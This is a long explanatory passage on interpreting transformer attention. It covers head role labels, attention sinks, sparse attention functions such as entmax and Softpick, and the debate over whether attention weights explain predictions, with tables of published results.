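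The head does this through its queries and keys. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones. In the model's ordinary vectors, countries and their own cities had an average similarity of 0.17. After the head had turned the countries into queries and the cities into keys, that average was −0.47, while the similarity to foreign cities was about zero. A country's own cities therefore get low scores, which leaves the foreign city with the highest score. Luger and colleagues call this same-set suppression.

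The pattern was much harder to see on ordinary text. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, the fourth head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the "a" in "we've had a real laugh". It did so because an earlier head had attended from that "a" to the name of a Zambian charity and added information about Zambia to the vector at "a". The attention map alone would not show a reader why the head linked a country's name to such an uninformative word.

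When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight on "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08, as same-set suppression predicts. With Lusaka, Zambia's capital, it was 0.10. They also tried the other 51 African countries, which should have kept the weight high. The median was 0.27, well above the 0.08 for Zambia but far below the original 0.87. So the head distinguishes Zambia from most other countries, but something else about "Ivory Coast" also made the weight unusually large. The researchers say they have isolated only part of what this head does with places, and some of the examples that activate it aren't about places.

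Luger and colleagues chose these heads because they were already known or looked promising, so the sample can't show how common each kind is. The study also focuses on where heads attend and what they copy rather than on how much the model's answers depend on them. Its strength is that it compares narrow tests with ordinary text. One head's role turned out to be broader than its usual test captures, a second head's role was one of three jobs it does, and a third's was probably a special case of a more general role. The fourth head's near-perfect score on artificial sentences left much of its behaviour unexplained.

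### Splitting heads into smaller units

If one head can have several jobs, the head may be the wrong unit to label. He, Wang and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* that one job may also be spread over several heads. They call this attention superposition. Their method, Lorsa, trains a replacement for each attention layer, with thousands of small units instead of a few dozen heads.

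Each unit can copy only one direction of information, so its output at a token is a single number multiplied by a fixed vector. Only the most active units contribute at each position. In Pythia-160M, a small language model, about 6,000 units replace the 12 heads in a layer, with 64 active at a time. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 32,000 units replace the 32 heads in a layer, with 128 active. The units are trained to reproduce the original layer's output. The sparsity limits how many units are active, but a single unit may still spread its attention over many tokens.

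Many of the units have narrow roles. Where a head performs induction in general, separate units handle induction on last names, on abbreviations and on the word "you". In Llama, three units together pass on the first number in "36 + 62 =". One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8, so only 36 fits all three. The final version of the paper, which He and colleagues presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, also describes induction units that match characters within tokens.

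About a quarter of the units draw on more than one of the original heads, which He and colleagues take as evidence for attention superposition. Luger and colleagues, writing a year after the first version, say they know of no confirmed example in a real language model. The two groups seem to use different standards. He and colleagues count any unit whose work is shared between heads, while Luger and colleagues require a behaviour that makes little sense in any single head and becomes clear only when several are viewed together. The unit for "you" meets only the first standard, because it is split almost evenly between two heads, each recognisable as an induction head by itself.

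The units may also be narrow partly because of the method. A unit that can copy only one direction can't copy whatever word it finds, so Lorsa has to divide general copying among many units. Luger and colleagues suggest that induction might be better understood as a single behaviour. On this view, the original head was the right unit for induction, though not for line widths and years.

Lorsa's units also aren't clearly easier to interpret than features from sparse autoencoders, an established method for splitting a layer's output into interpretable directions. He and colleagues had a language model describe both, then scored how well the descriptions held up. Across 24 comparisons, Lorsa scored higher in six, lower in three and about the same in 15. Most of its units never became active. Groups of 64 or 128 units also share the same query and key matrices, so a reader may not be able to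 understand each unit separately.

Results from an image model give another reason to doubt that the head is always the natural unit. In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) studied ViT-B, an image-classifying transformer with 12 heads in each of its 12 layers. They estimated how much each dimension of each head contributed to the model's answer, then summed the contributions within each head. If heads specialise, a few of a layer's 12 totals should be much larger than the rest for any given picture.

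They measured this with the Hoyer index, which is 0 when all 12 totals are equal and 1 when a single head contributes everything. The real heads scored only slightly higher than random groups of dimensions, and the gap was well within the variation between pictures. Single dimensions were much more selective. The researchers conclude that the heads are minimally specialised, with the active dimensions scattered across all of them.

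The index would miss some kinds of specialisation. For example, it would be 0 if every head had a different job and every picture needed all 12 jobs equally. The result also comes from one image model, and Bair and colleagues found strong effects from single heads in language models. But the comparison with random groups is a useful way to test whether the boundaries between heads mean anything before naming the heads, and studies of language heads rarely include it.

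### How much a role label is worth

Bair and colleagues searched for heads that hold hazardous knowledge, using a test with questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. In two small Llama models, removing a single head reduced the score to about 25%, the level expected from guessing. Removing it had the same effect on a general exam with the same four-option format, but hardly changed the results of other language tests. The head apparently helps the model answer multiple-choice questions that need knowledge, whether or not that knowledge is dangerous. With only the first test, it could easily have been mislabelled as a hazardous-knowledge head, and removing it to make the model safer would mostly have damaged the model's ability to answer multiple-choice questions.

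A role label from a narrow dataset describes what the head does on that kind of text. The label is often accurate and repeatable, as the 98% for same-set suppression shows, and it suggests what to test next. It doesn't show that the head does nothing else, and the name usually reflects the researcher's task more than the rule the head follows. Labels deserve more confidence when they predict behaviour on new text, when random heads provide a control, and when removing the head harms the named ability much more than other abilities. The two arithmetic heads in Llama come closest to this standard.

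Narrow data is a smaller problem for the heads of the adaptively sparse translation model. That model only translated sentences, and Correia and colleagues measured its heads' roles on the same kind of sentences, whereas a chatbot's heads process poems, code and exam questions. Exact zeros also make exceptions to a role easier to find, but they would not show how many roles a head has. In a sparse attention map, the line-width head would still attend to line breaks, word pieces and the first digits of years, and a reader who looked only at line breaks would still misname it.

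## What can a single attention weight tell you?

Suppose a head at "sat" gives "cat" a weight of 0.67. This means only that the head multiplied the value vector at "cat" by 0.67 before adding it to its output. An attention map leaves out much of what readers would need to draw the conclusions they usually want, such as that "cat" was relevant to the head or that the word affected the model's answer. Weights of exactly zero supply only some of the missing information.

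### When a head has nothing to read

Softmax makes each row of attention weights sum to one, so a head has to put its weight somewhere even if no token is useful. Barbero and colleagues found a head in the language model Gemma 7B that responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to a marker at the start of the text. Guo and colleagues found a head in Llama 2 7B that attends to varied tokens in code but mostly to the first token in Wikipedia articles.

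In both cases the unused weight goes to an attention sink. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023) described sinks in decoder language models and in BERT. The usual measure is the sink rate, the share of heads whose average weight on the first token exceeds 0.3. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reported a sink rate of 94% for Llama 3.1 8B on passages of up to 64 tokens.

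Translation models have sinks too. Mutisya and Mugane (2026), in *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*, studied NLLB-200, Meta's model for 200 languages, as it translated 1,000 English sentences into Swahili, Kikuyu, Somali and Luo. Across all layers and heads, 78% to 87% of the cross-attention weight went to structural markers, mainly the one that ends the source sentence, and only 9% to 17% went to words and word pieces. Averaging these maps to find out which source words the model uses would mostly show the end marker.

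Mutisya and Mugane's remedy is to delete markers and punctuation from each row and scale up the remaining weights to sum to one. This can make an idle head appear active. If the end marker has a weight of 0.99 and two words have 0.006 and 0.004, rescaling raises the words' weights to 0.6 and 0.4. The paper's comparisons between languages also need checking. It reports average entropies of 6.5 to 6.9 bits per row after filtering, but the maximum for a sentence of 22 tokens, the paper's average, is about 4.5 bits. Elsewhere it reports the words' share of the original weight as 30% to 35%, which contradicts its own table.

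### Why some tasks need a sink

*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that softmax can't do certain tasks without a sink. The task in the proof resembles what the apostrophe head does. Each sequence begins with a start marker and contains one trigger token. At the trigger, the model must output the average of all the tokens so far except the start marker, and everywhere else it must output zero.

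For a one-layer softmax model, the proof shows that as the worst error shrinks towards zero, the weight on the start marker approaches one at every position except the trigger. The argument is by contradiction. Suppose a fixed share of the weight at those positions fell on ordinary tokens. The output there has to be zero, so the value vectors of those tokens would have to be almost zero. But the model uses the same value vectors to compute the average at the trigger, so it couldn't distinguish two sequences with different averages. Only the start marker can have a value of zero without causing errors at the trigger, because the average leaves it out.

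In a deeper softmax model, at least one layer must have such a sink at some position. A model with ReLU attention, which replaces negative scores with zero and doesn't make the weights sum to one, can solve the task with no weight on the start marker. Ran-Milo trained small models on sequences of 16 tokens, and they behaved as the theory predicts.

The proof also applies to any other attention function that meets two conditions: the weights in a row must sum to more than some positive minimum, and adding a token must never raise another token's weight. Ran-Milo doesn't discuss α-entmax, but it meets both. Its weights sum to one, and adding a token never lowers the threshold τ, so no other token's weight rises. A one-layer α-entmax model would therefore also need a sink for this task.

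We can't tell from the proof how many sinks in real models come from heads that need to stay idle. *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* (2026) offers another explanation, in which training with softmax tends to concentrate the weights and can produce sinks by itself. A large weight on the first token is a good reason to suspect that a head is idle, but we have to check the model's output to confirm it.

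### The same sink can have different causes

Over half the weight in many GPT-2 maps falls on the first token, and the word at that position has almost nothing to do with it. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, traced the cause by splitting up the attention score. A query in GPT-2 is the sum of a part that depends on the reading position and a learned constant *b*, the query bias. Leaving out the scaling, the score between reading position *i* and position *j* is

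score = (variable part of query *i*) · key *j* + *b* · key *j*.

The second term is the same for every reading position. In most of GPT-2's deeper layers, it is far larger for the first token than for any other, so reading positions throughout the text tend to attend to that token.

The attention weight on the first token is large because of how GPT-2 represents word order. The model adds a learned vector for each position to the token's vector. The first layer's feed-forward network turns the vector for position one into a signal with extreme values in three coordinates. In later layers, the query bias and the key matrix together respond most strongly to these coordinates.

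To test this account, the researchers changed one part at a time and measured the average attention weight on the first token. They used 300 passages of ordinary text, maths problems and code, each 40 tokens long. They averaged over the second half of each passage and all heads in layers 4 to 11.

| Change to the model | Average weight on the first token |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Erase the first token's content but keep its position | 0.561 |
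| Give the first position the second position's vector | 0.017 |
| Remove the query bias | 0.251 |
| Zero the three key-matrix columns for the extreme coordinates | 0.367 |
| Zero three random columns of the key matrix | 0.563 |

Erasing the word barely changes the attention weight, but changing its position vector almost eliminates the attention sink. Removing the bias shrinks the sink but doesn't eliminate it, so other parts of the model must also contribute.

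Llama models have no query bias of this kind and form their sinks by a different route. In a decoder, the first position can attend only to itself. Every later position averages several value vectors, and averaging vectors that point in different directions produces a shorter one. Peng and colleagues use a simple model in which all value vectors have length 1 and any two have an average cosine similarity of *c*. The expected squared length of a head's output is then

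*c* + (1 − *c*) Σ *p*ᵢ².

At the first position the only weight is 1, so the squared length is 1. With *c* = 0.25 and four equal weights, the squared length is about 0.44, so the length is about 0.66. In the first layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the measured length falls from 0.87 at the first position to 0.59 at the 65th. The feed-forward networks amplify this difference, and within two blocks the first position holds a very long vector that points in nearly the same direction for every text.

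This route doesn't depend on the start marker. When Peng and colleagues removed the marker from Llama 3.1 8B's input, the sink rate from the third layer onwards stayed at about 95%. In Mistral 7B, the same change cut the overall sink rate from 87% to 2%, so that model relies on the marker. The attention maps of all three models have a heavily weighted first column, so it takes experiments on the models to show that the causes differ.

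### Do sparse heads have sinks?

There seem to be no direct measurements of attention sinks in α-entmax language models. Huang, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue in *Threshold Differential Attention for Sink-Free, Ultra-Sparse, and Non-Dispersive Language Modeling* that methods like α-entmax don't solve the sink problem because their attention weights still sum to one. They trained an entmax model in which 43% of the weights were zero, but their plot of sinks includes only softmax and their own method.

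The closest evidence is in *Softpick* (Zuhri, Fuadi and Aji, 2025), which tested a "rectified-only" softmax that drops every token with a negative score and applies softmax to the rest. If any tokens remain, their weights sum to one. After a short training run of a 340-million-parameter model, 61% of the attention weights were exactly zero. About 26% of the heads still had a sink, compared with 35% under ordinary softmax.

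α-entmax sets its threshold differently, so its sink rate could be higher or lower. One reason to expect fewer sinks is that a sparse head can put all its weight on one token at any position. The unaveraged output that marks out the first position in Llama would then be less distinctive. But GPT-2's route doesn't rely on that signal, and α-entmax heads have the same need for somewhere to put unused weight.

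Selecting a limited number of tokens before the softmax doesn't remove attention sinks. In the model that *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) describes, many heads give substantial weight to the first token even though the selector isn't required to include it.

Sigmoid attention helps separate the effect of zero weights from the effect of requiring weights to add up to a fixed total. It gives each token a weight between 0 and 1 independently of the others, so the weights have no fixed total, and none is exactly zero. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found no sinks in sigmoid models of up to a billion parameters. Sinks can therefore disappear without any zero weights, even though they can also persist when most weights are zero.

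If an α-entmax head uses a sink, its idle rows could put all their weight on the first token and exactly zero on the others. That would make these rows easy to count, but a reader could also mistake them for the most decisive rows in the attention map.

### Functions that let a head switch off

Softmax and α-entmax depend only on the differences between scores. Adding 10 to every score in a row changes nothing, so neither function can represent the case in which every token matches badly. Functions that compare each score with a fixed zero point can:

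| Score | Softmax | 1.5-entmax | ReLU or Softpick |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0 |
| −2 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0 |
| −3 | 0.09 | 0 | 0 |

Biao Zhang, Ivan Titov and Rico Sennrich introduced rectified linear attention, or ReLA, in 2021. It uses positive scores as weights and sets the other weights to zero, then normalises the head's output to keep training stable. In translation models, they found that some heads learned to attend to nothing for some queries. They also found that cross-attention matched the alignment between source and target words better with ReLA than with sparse versions of softmax. This alignment test is stronger evidence than tidy-looking attention maps because it compares the maps with an outside standard.

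The size of a ReLA weight is hard to interpret. Because of the normalisation, doubling every weight in a row leaves the output unchanged, and a row whose only nonzero weight is 0.01 can have as large an output as one whose only nonzero weight is 10. The head is clearly off only when every weight in the row is zero.

When Huang and colleagues retrained ReLA in a language model with 162 million parameters, 94% of the attention weights were zero, but the loss on held-out text was higher than with softmax (3.166 against 3.120). They suggest that in longer texts, more unrelated tokens score above zero by chance. Their method raises this threshold as the text gets longer and subtracts a second attention map from the first. It reached a loss of 3.119 with 99% of the weights at zero, and the first token got no more weight than it would if attention were spread evenly. The subtraction can make weights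 negative, so a reader also has to work out what it means for a head to subtract a token's value.

Softpick, the function that Zuhri and colleagues propose, stays closer to softmax. The weight for score *x*ᵢ is

max(*e*^*x*ᵢ − 1, 0) / Σ |*e*^*x*ⱼ − 1|.

Tokens with negative scores get no weight but still count in the denominator, so the weights can sum to less than one. For scores of 1, −1 and −2, the first token gets 0.53 and the others get zero. Removing the last token raises the first token's weight to 0.73. A token with zero weight can therefore affect the head's output here, whereas under α-entmax, removing such a token leaves the output unchanged.

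Zuhri and colleagues compared several functions in the same short training runs:

| Attention function | Heads with a sink | Weights of exactly zero |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 34.9% | 0.2% |
| Rectified-only softmax | 25.6% | 60.7% |
| Softmax with a learned sink | 8.8% | 0.05% |
| Softmax with a gated output | 2.0% | 0.7% |
| Softpick | 0% | 92.7% |

(The zeros in the softmax rows without rectification come from numbers too small for the computer to store.)

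A learned sink is an extra score that takes a share of the softmax weight without passing on any value. It only partly prevents attention from collecting on the first token. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* reports that the first token remained the main sink in some heads after the researchers added a learned sink, which they left out of the final model.

Gated attention multiplies the output of softmax attention by a learned gate between 0 and 1. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that this eliminated sinks in models with 1 billion and 15 billion parameters. Softmax still makes the weights sum to one, but the gate can silence a head without a sink. However, the attention map doesn't show the gate. A head could give "cat" a weight of 0.9 while a gate of 0.01 removes almost all of the head's output, so the reader needs both numbers.

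With Softpick, the attention map itself shows when a head is off. In the fully trained 340-million-parameter model, one head that had a clear sink under softmax gave no weight to any token in a passage about neural networks, but attended to a few specific tokens in two other passages. Zuhri and colleagues describe the maps as more legible, though they didn't test this with readers.

Letting heads switch off can make larger models less accurate. A model with 1.8 billion parameters predicted the last word of a passage correctly 43.5% of the time with Softpick and 49.4% of the time with softmax. One possible reason is that too many heads stay off. By the end of training, 21% of the heads in the larger Softpick model produced practically no output for at least 95% of tokens, compared with 9% in the smaller one.

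In the smaller model, at least some of these heads were inactive on almost all tokens but essential on the few where they became active. When the researchers removed these heads, the model's accuracy on the same test fell from 37.0% to 19.0%. Removing them from the larger model hardly changed its accuracy.

### Large weights on small vectors

What a head takes from a token depends on the token's value vector as well as its weight. Suppose a head attends to two tokens, a full stop and "cat":

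| Token | Weight | Value vector | Weight × value | Length of the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full stop | 0.9 | (0.1, 0) | (0.09, 0) | 0.09 |
| cat | 0.1 | (3, 4) | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.50 |

The head's output is (0.39, 0.4). The full stop has nine times the weight of "cat", but "cat" contributes a vector more than five times as long. Goro Kobayashi and colleagues made this point in 2020 and proposed measuring the length of the weighted vector instead of the weight alone.

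Multiplying each attention weight by the length of its value vector matters most for sinks. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, notes that sink tokens such as BERT's sentence separator get high weights but have small value vectors. A head that puts nearly all its weight on such a token therefore adds very little to the model's running sum, and many sinks shrink after the correction.

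Contributions can cancel, so their lengths don't fully show how tokens affect the head's output. Two tokens with weights of 0.5 and values of (1, 0) and (−1, 0) each contribute a vector of length 0.5, but the head's output is zero. It is also better to measure the vectors after the head's output matrix has transformed them, as Ferrando and Voita did in Llama 2, because that matrix can shrink some directions and stretch others.

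An attention weight of exactly zero removes a token's value vector from the head's output, however long that vector is. A softmax weight of 0.01 doesn't guarantee a small contribution, because a value vector a hundred times as long as another's can make up for a weight a hundred times as small. For tokens with nonzero weights, the reader still has to check the value vectors.

### What a position holds after several layers

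By a late layer, the column labelled "river" holds mixed information from several tokens, as Gino Brunner and colleagues stressed in a 2020 study. Information about "river" may also have moved to other columns.

In a six-layer model, "bank" can receive information about the river even if it gives "river" zero weight in the last layer. The position of "flooded" may attend to "river" in the fifth layer, and "bank" may then attend to "flooded" in the sixth. The zero weight rules out only a direct transfer from "river" to "bank" in the last layer.

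The number of indirect routes grows quickly. Suppose every position reads three others in each layer. An output in the sixth layer draws on three positions from the fifth, each of those draws on three from the fourth, and so on:

3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 3⁶ = 729 paths.

If all the weights are one third, each path carries 1/729 of the total, about 0.14%. Many paths can begin at the same token. For example, if each position attends to itself and its two immediate neighbours, the 729 paths begin at only 13 different tokens, with 141 beginning at the output's own position and one at each of the two tokens six places away. If the three positions are scattered instead, three layers give 27 paths, which could carry information from every token in a 20-token sentence.

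Sparsity makes this count much smaller. Under softmax, every position in a 20-token encoder attends to all 20 tokens, which gives 20⁶, or 64 million, paths. But the figure of 729 is for one head per layer. With eight heads that each attend to three tokens, a path has 24 options at each step, which gives 24⁶ paths, about 191 million, compared with about 17 trillion under softmax. Skip connections add more routes, since information can also stay where it is. Even with quite sparse maps, there are too many paths for a person to read one by one.

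Exact zeros allow a computer to rule out some sources completely. It can follow the non-zero weights and skip connections backwards from the output through every head and layer. If no route leads to a token, that token's value vectors can't have reached the output. The token could still have had an effect through its key, by changing how much weight other tokens received.

It is less clear whether α-entmax reduces mixing in practice. In *Vision Transformers Need Better Token Interaction*, Su (2026) trained a small image model that treats patches of a picture as tokens. Replacing softmax with 1.5-entmax in every layer made the patch vectors better for marking out objects. On one standard test, the score for overlap with the correct regions rose from 42.8 to 48.8, while whole-image classification accuracy rose slightly, from 69.5% to 70.1%.

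Su proposes that softmax lets information about the whole picture spread into patches where it doesn't belong, and that zero weights limit the spread. The result fits this explanation, but the study measures how useful the vectors are, not how information moves between patches. The gains on two other object-marking tests were smaller, about one and two points, and Su hasn't yet repeated the training to check whether they hold up.

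In a decoder, the first position is an exception, because its vector never receives information from other tokens. Its column is therefore the only one whose label stays accurate in every layer, and it is also the column that most often serves as a sink.

### Why the key matched, and what the head copied

An attention score adds up everything in the query that matches something in the key. If "cat" scores 3, its meaning might account for 1 point and its position for 2, or the other way round, and the weight would be the same. GPT-2's attention sink is the clearest case, since the first token keeps its weight after its content is gone. The head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that linked "Ivory" to the word "a" is a harder case to recognise, because an earlier head had put information about Zambia there.

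The attention map doesn't show what the head copied either. The value matrix selects some of the information at a position and discards the rest, so two heads can give "cat" the same weight while one passes on that it is a noun and the other that it is an animal. In Busigin and Pinter's word-joining heads, too, the difference came from the values and hardly at all from the attention patterns. Replacing softmax with α-entmax would shorten the list of tokens to investigate, but researchers would still have to test what matched and what the head passed on for each one.

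A weight of zero can also mislead, because even a relevant token gets zero if others score far enough above it. If "river" and "shore" both suggest the same meaning of "bank", a sharp head may give all its weight to "river" and none to "shore" because "river" scores slightly higher. If "river" were missing from the sentence, the same head might give all its weight to "shore".

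## Do sparse weights point to the inputs that drive a prediction?

People often read attention maps to explain a particular output, for example to find which words in a film review led a model to rate it as negative. The short list of words that sparse attention gives non-zero weight looks like such an explanation. In 2019, three papers disagreed about whether attention weights can explain predictions. They studied softmax models, and researchers later applied some of the same tests to sparse attention.

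### The dispute over softmax attention

The text classifiers in these papers are much simpler than a transformer with 144 heads. An encoder, usually an LSTM that processes the text in both directions (a BiLSTM), produces a vector for each word. An attention layer gives each vector a weight, and an output layer classifies the weighted average. Most of these models have only one row of weights to read, which should make attention easier to use as an explanation.

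Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that if attention explains a prediction, words with more weight should also matter more by other measures of feature importance. They used gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to a small change in a word's input, and deletion, which measures how much the output changes when the word is removed.

They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which looks at every pair of words in a text and checks whether both rankings put the pair in the same order:

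τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs.

A τ of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they agree no more than they would by chance. At 0.37, just over two thirds of the pairs are in the same order in both rankings.

| Task | Attention and gradient, BiLSTM | Attention and deletion, BiLSTM | Attention and gradient, words encoded separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
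| Sentences from reviews (SST) | 0.38–0.40 | 0.33–0.34 | 0.69 |
| Hockey or baseball posts (20News) | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Diabetes in hospital notes | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI) | 0.36–0.42 | 0.43–0.44 | 0.53–0.59 |

(The ranges cover the different answers a model can give.)

Kendall's τ counts every pair of words equally, so many unimportant words in arbitrary order could lower it. Jain and Wallace acknowledged this, but pointed out that the gradient and deletion rankings usually agreed with each other much better than with attention, although the same noise affects both comparisons. Attention also agreed much better with these rankings when the encoder processed each word separately.

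In their second test, Jain and Wallace changed only the model's attention weights. For one negative review, the model's output was 0.01, where 1 is fully positive, and the original weights suggest that "waste", in the phrase "what a waste of time", was largely responsible. Jain and Wallace found another set of weights that emphasised "was" instead and gave the same output. Randomly shuffling the original weights typically changed the output by only 0.006.

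For each dataset, they then searched for attention weights that differed as much as possible from the original weights while keeping the classifier's output within 0.01 of its original value. For many texts, they found weights that were almost as different as they could be. The main exception was hospital notes that the model had classified as diabetic, where a few words are decisive and moving weight away from them changed the output.

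In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) asked only whether attention identifies the vectors that matter to the attention layer itself, leaving aside which words those vectors came from. Using models that sorted texts into five or ten classes, they set chosen weights to zero, scaled up the others to sum to one, and checked whether the model's decision changed.

Removing the item with the highest weight usually had more effect than removing a random one. But in models that attend to whole sentences, removing the top sentence left the decision unchanged about 86% to 91% of the time. This may be partly because several sentences carry the same clue, as when a question about sport mentions the sport more than once.

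They also removed items in ranked order until the decision changed, which should take fewer removals with a better ranking. They compared ranking by attention weight with ranking by the gradient with respect to each weight. In every model with an encoder, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals in at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention ranking did. When attention covered individual words, the decision often didn't change until most of the words were removed, so the few words that stand out in a softmax map were often not enough to account for it.

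### What the reply conceded

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They found the correlation results convincing but objected to the altered weights, because Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each text without asking whether any trained model would produce them. For an average IMDb review, a classifier with two possible answers reduces 179 weights to a single number, so it is unsurprising that many sets of weights lead to the same answer. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can provide *an* explanation without providing the only one.

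Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests. The first replaces the learned weights with equal ones. If the model does just as well, the learned weights contribute little to its performance, and there is little point in using them to explain its predictions. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of positive cases a classifier finds with the share of its positive answers that are right. Equal weights lowered the score only from 0.942 to 0.934 on 20News, but from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes notes. Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped 20News and another news dataset from their later tests, and considered SST borderline.

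Their second test measured how much attention varies between eight models that differ only in their random starting values. The weights already varied a lot on notes without diabetes, so finding very different weights for those notes is less impressive than it seems.

For the third test, they took the attention weights from a trained LSTM and gave them to a simpler model that processes each word separately. If the weights say something about the words themselves, they should help this model too. For the fourth, they trained a complete "adversary" to match the original model's predictions while attending as differently as possible, then tried its weights in the simpler model as well:

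| Weights given to the simpler model | IMDb | SST | Diabetes | Anaemia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.863 | 0.812 | 0.404 | 0.873 |
| Weights it learned itself | 0.888 | 0.817 | 0.699 | 0.920 |
| The LSTM's attention weights | 0.905 | 0.824 | 0.753 | 0.931 |
| The adversary's attention weights | 0.700 | 0.592 | 0.503 | 0.932 |

The simpler model performed better with the LSTM's weights than with weights it learned itself, so ordinary attention carries information about which words matter. On IMDb and SST, it performed worse with the adversary's weights than with equal weights.

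But the fourth test also supported Jain and Wallace. On IMDb, an adversary with clearly different attention scored 0.906, compared with 0.902 for the original model. On SST, attention could change by almost any amount without harming the predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that these results should make people cautious about looking to attention for the one faithful explanation of a prediction. Despite their opposing titles, the two papers therefore agreed that softmax attention contains some information about important words, but that a model can reach the same answers with quite different weights.

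### Why attention over raw inputs is an easier case

Both groups found that attention was a better guide when the model did not mix information between words before applying attention. Jain and Wallace's correlations on IMDb were nearly twice as high when words were encoded separately. Serrano and Smith also trained models without an encoder, and in these models attention ranked words about as well as gradients did, or better.

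Suppose a classifier scores each word from that word's vector alone, turns the scores into weights with α-entmax, and classifies the weighted average of the vectors. Removing a word with zero weight doesn't change the output of α-entmax attention, so a reader could delete every such word without changing the prediction.

An encoder moves information between positions before the attention layer weights them, so a word with zero weight can still affect the prediction. In the review "not bad", for example, a BiLSTM can put the meaning of the whole phrase into the vector at "bad". The attention layer could then give "bad" all the weight and "not" none. Deleting "not" would still change the prediction from positive to negative, because the vector at "bad" would change. The zero weight correctly shows that the attention layer took nothing from the position of "not", but it is weak evidence about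 the word's effect on the prediction.

This explanation also fits the adversary's poor weights. When the whole model trains together, its encoder can move information to whichever positions the attention layer weights most heavily. Those weights work with that encoder's vectors but are useless to a model that only has the original words.

In Serrano and Smith's models with a single attention layer, removing the encoder lowered accuracy by 3.2 to 6.4 percentage points, for example from 62.3% to 58.2% on Yelp reviews. Even without an encoder, the weights don't fully explain a prediction, since a word with a large weight can have a vector that hardly affects the output.

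### Testing sparse attention on text classifiers

In *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021) ran the most direct test of sparse attention as an explanation. They trained classifiers on IMDb, SST and 20News with either a BiLSTM encoder or a transformer encoder with two layers and one head per layer. An attention layer weighted the encoder's output vectors using softmax, sparsemax or sparsegen.

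Sparsegen is an adjustable version of sparsemax. For scores *z*, it chooses the weights *p* that minimise

‖*p* − *z*‖² − λ‖*p*‖², with λ below 1.

Expanding the squares shows that this is the same as dividing every score by 1 − λ and then applying sparsemax, so a larger λ makes attention sparser. In the earlier example, "cat", "sat" and "The" score 2.0, 1.6 and 0.2. At λ = 0, which is ordinary sparsemax, their weights are 0.7, 0.3 and 0. At λ = 0.5 the scores double and the weights become 0.9, 0.1 and 0. At λ = −3 the scores shrink to a quarter, and all three words get some weight.

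Meister and colleagues first asked whether the vector at each position mostly reflects a single input word, either the one at that position or another. For each vector, they used gradients to measure how much each input word influenced it, then calculated the normalised entropy of those influences, which ranges from 0 (one word has all the influence) to 1 (every word has an equal share).

| Encoder and attention | IMDb | 20News | SST |
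|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM, softmax | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| BiLSTM, sparsemax | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| Transformer, softmax | 0.76 | 0.48 | 0.73 |
| Transformer, sparsemax | 0.72 | 0.46 | 0.63 |

These values are high. In an IMDb review of 179 tokens, an entropy of 0.72 corresponds to about 42 tokens having equal influence and the rest having none. A sparse map that picks out ten positions could therefore draw on a large part of the review.

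Meister and colleagues suggested that sparse attention may encourage the encoder to mix words more. This table doesn't support that, since sparsemax has the lower entropy in five of the six comparisons. The differences are small, though, and the largest is 0.10, in the transformer trained on SST, where the standard deviations are 0.09 for softmax and 0.08 for sparsemax. With hundreds or thousands of test texts, a small difference in averages could still be real, but it would mean slightly less mixing with sparse attention.

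They had better evidence that encoders can move information between positions. When they forced the attention in a trained IMDb BiLSTM model to change and kept its other parameters fixed, accuracy fell from 90% to 76%. When they trained a new model to attend differently, accuracy stayed at 90%. They concluded that the new model had probably moved information about words to other positions.

### Attention, internal vectors and input words

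They next compared attention weights with feature importance, as Jain and Wallace had done, but measured importance both for the input words and for the encoder's vectors. The preprint of *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* (2021) has an appendix with the full results. These are the average correlations with gradient-based importance:

| Encoder and dataset | Encoder's vectors: softmax | Encoder's vectors: sparsemax | Input words: softmax | Input words: sparsemax |
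|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM, IMDb | 0.77 | 0.98 | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| BiLSTM, 20News | 0.78 | 0.98 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| BiLSTM, SST | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Transformer, IMDb | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Transformer, 20News | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| Transformer, SST | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.67 |

Attention agreed much better with the importance of the encoder's vectors than with the importance of the words, and sparsemax widened this gap in most models. The authors accept that sparse attention may help to identify influential internal vectors, but they object to inferring from those vectors which words were influential.

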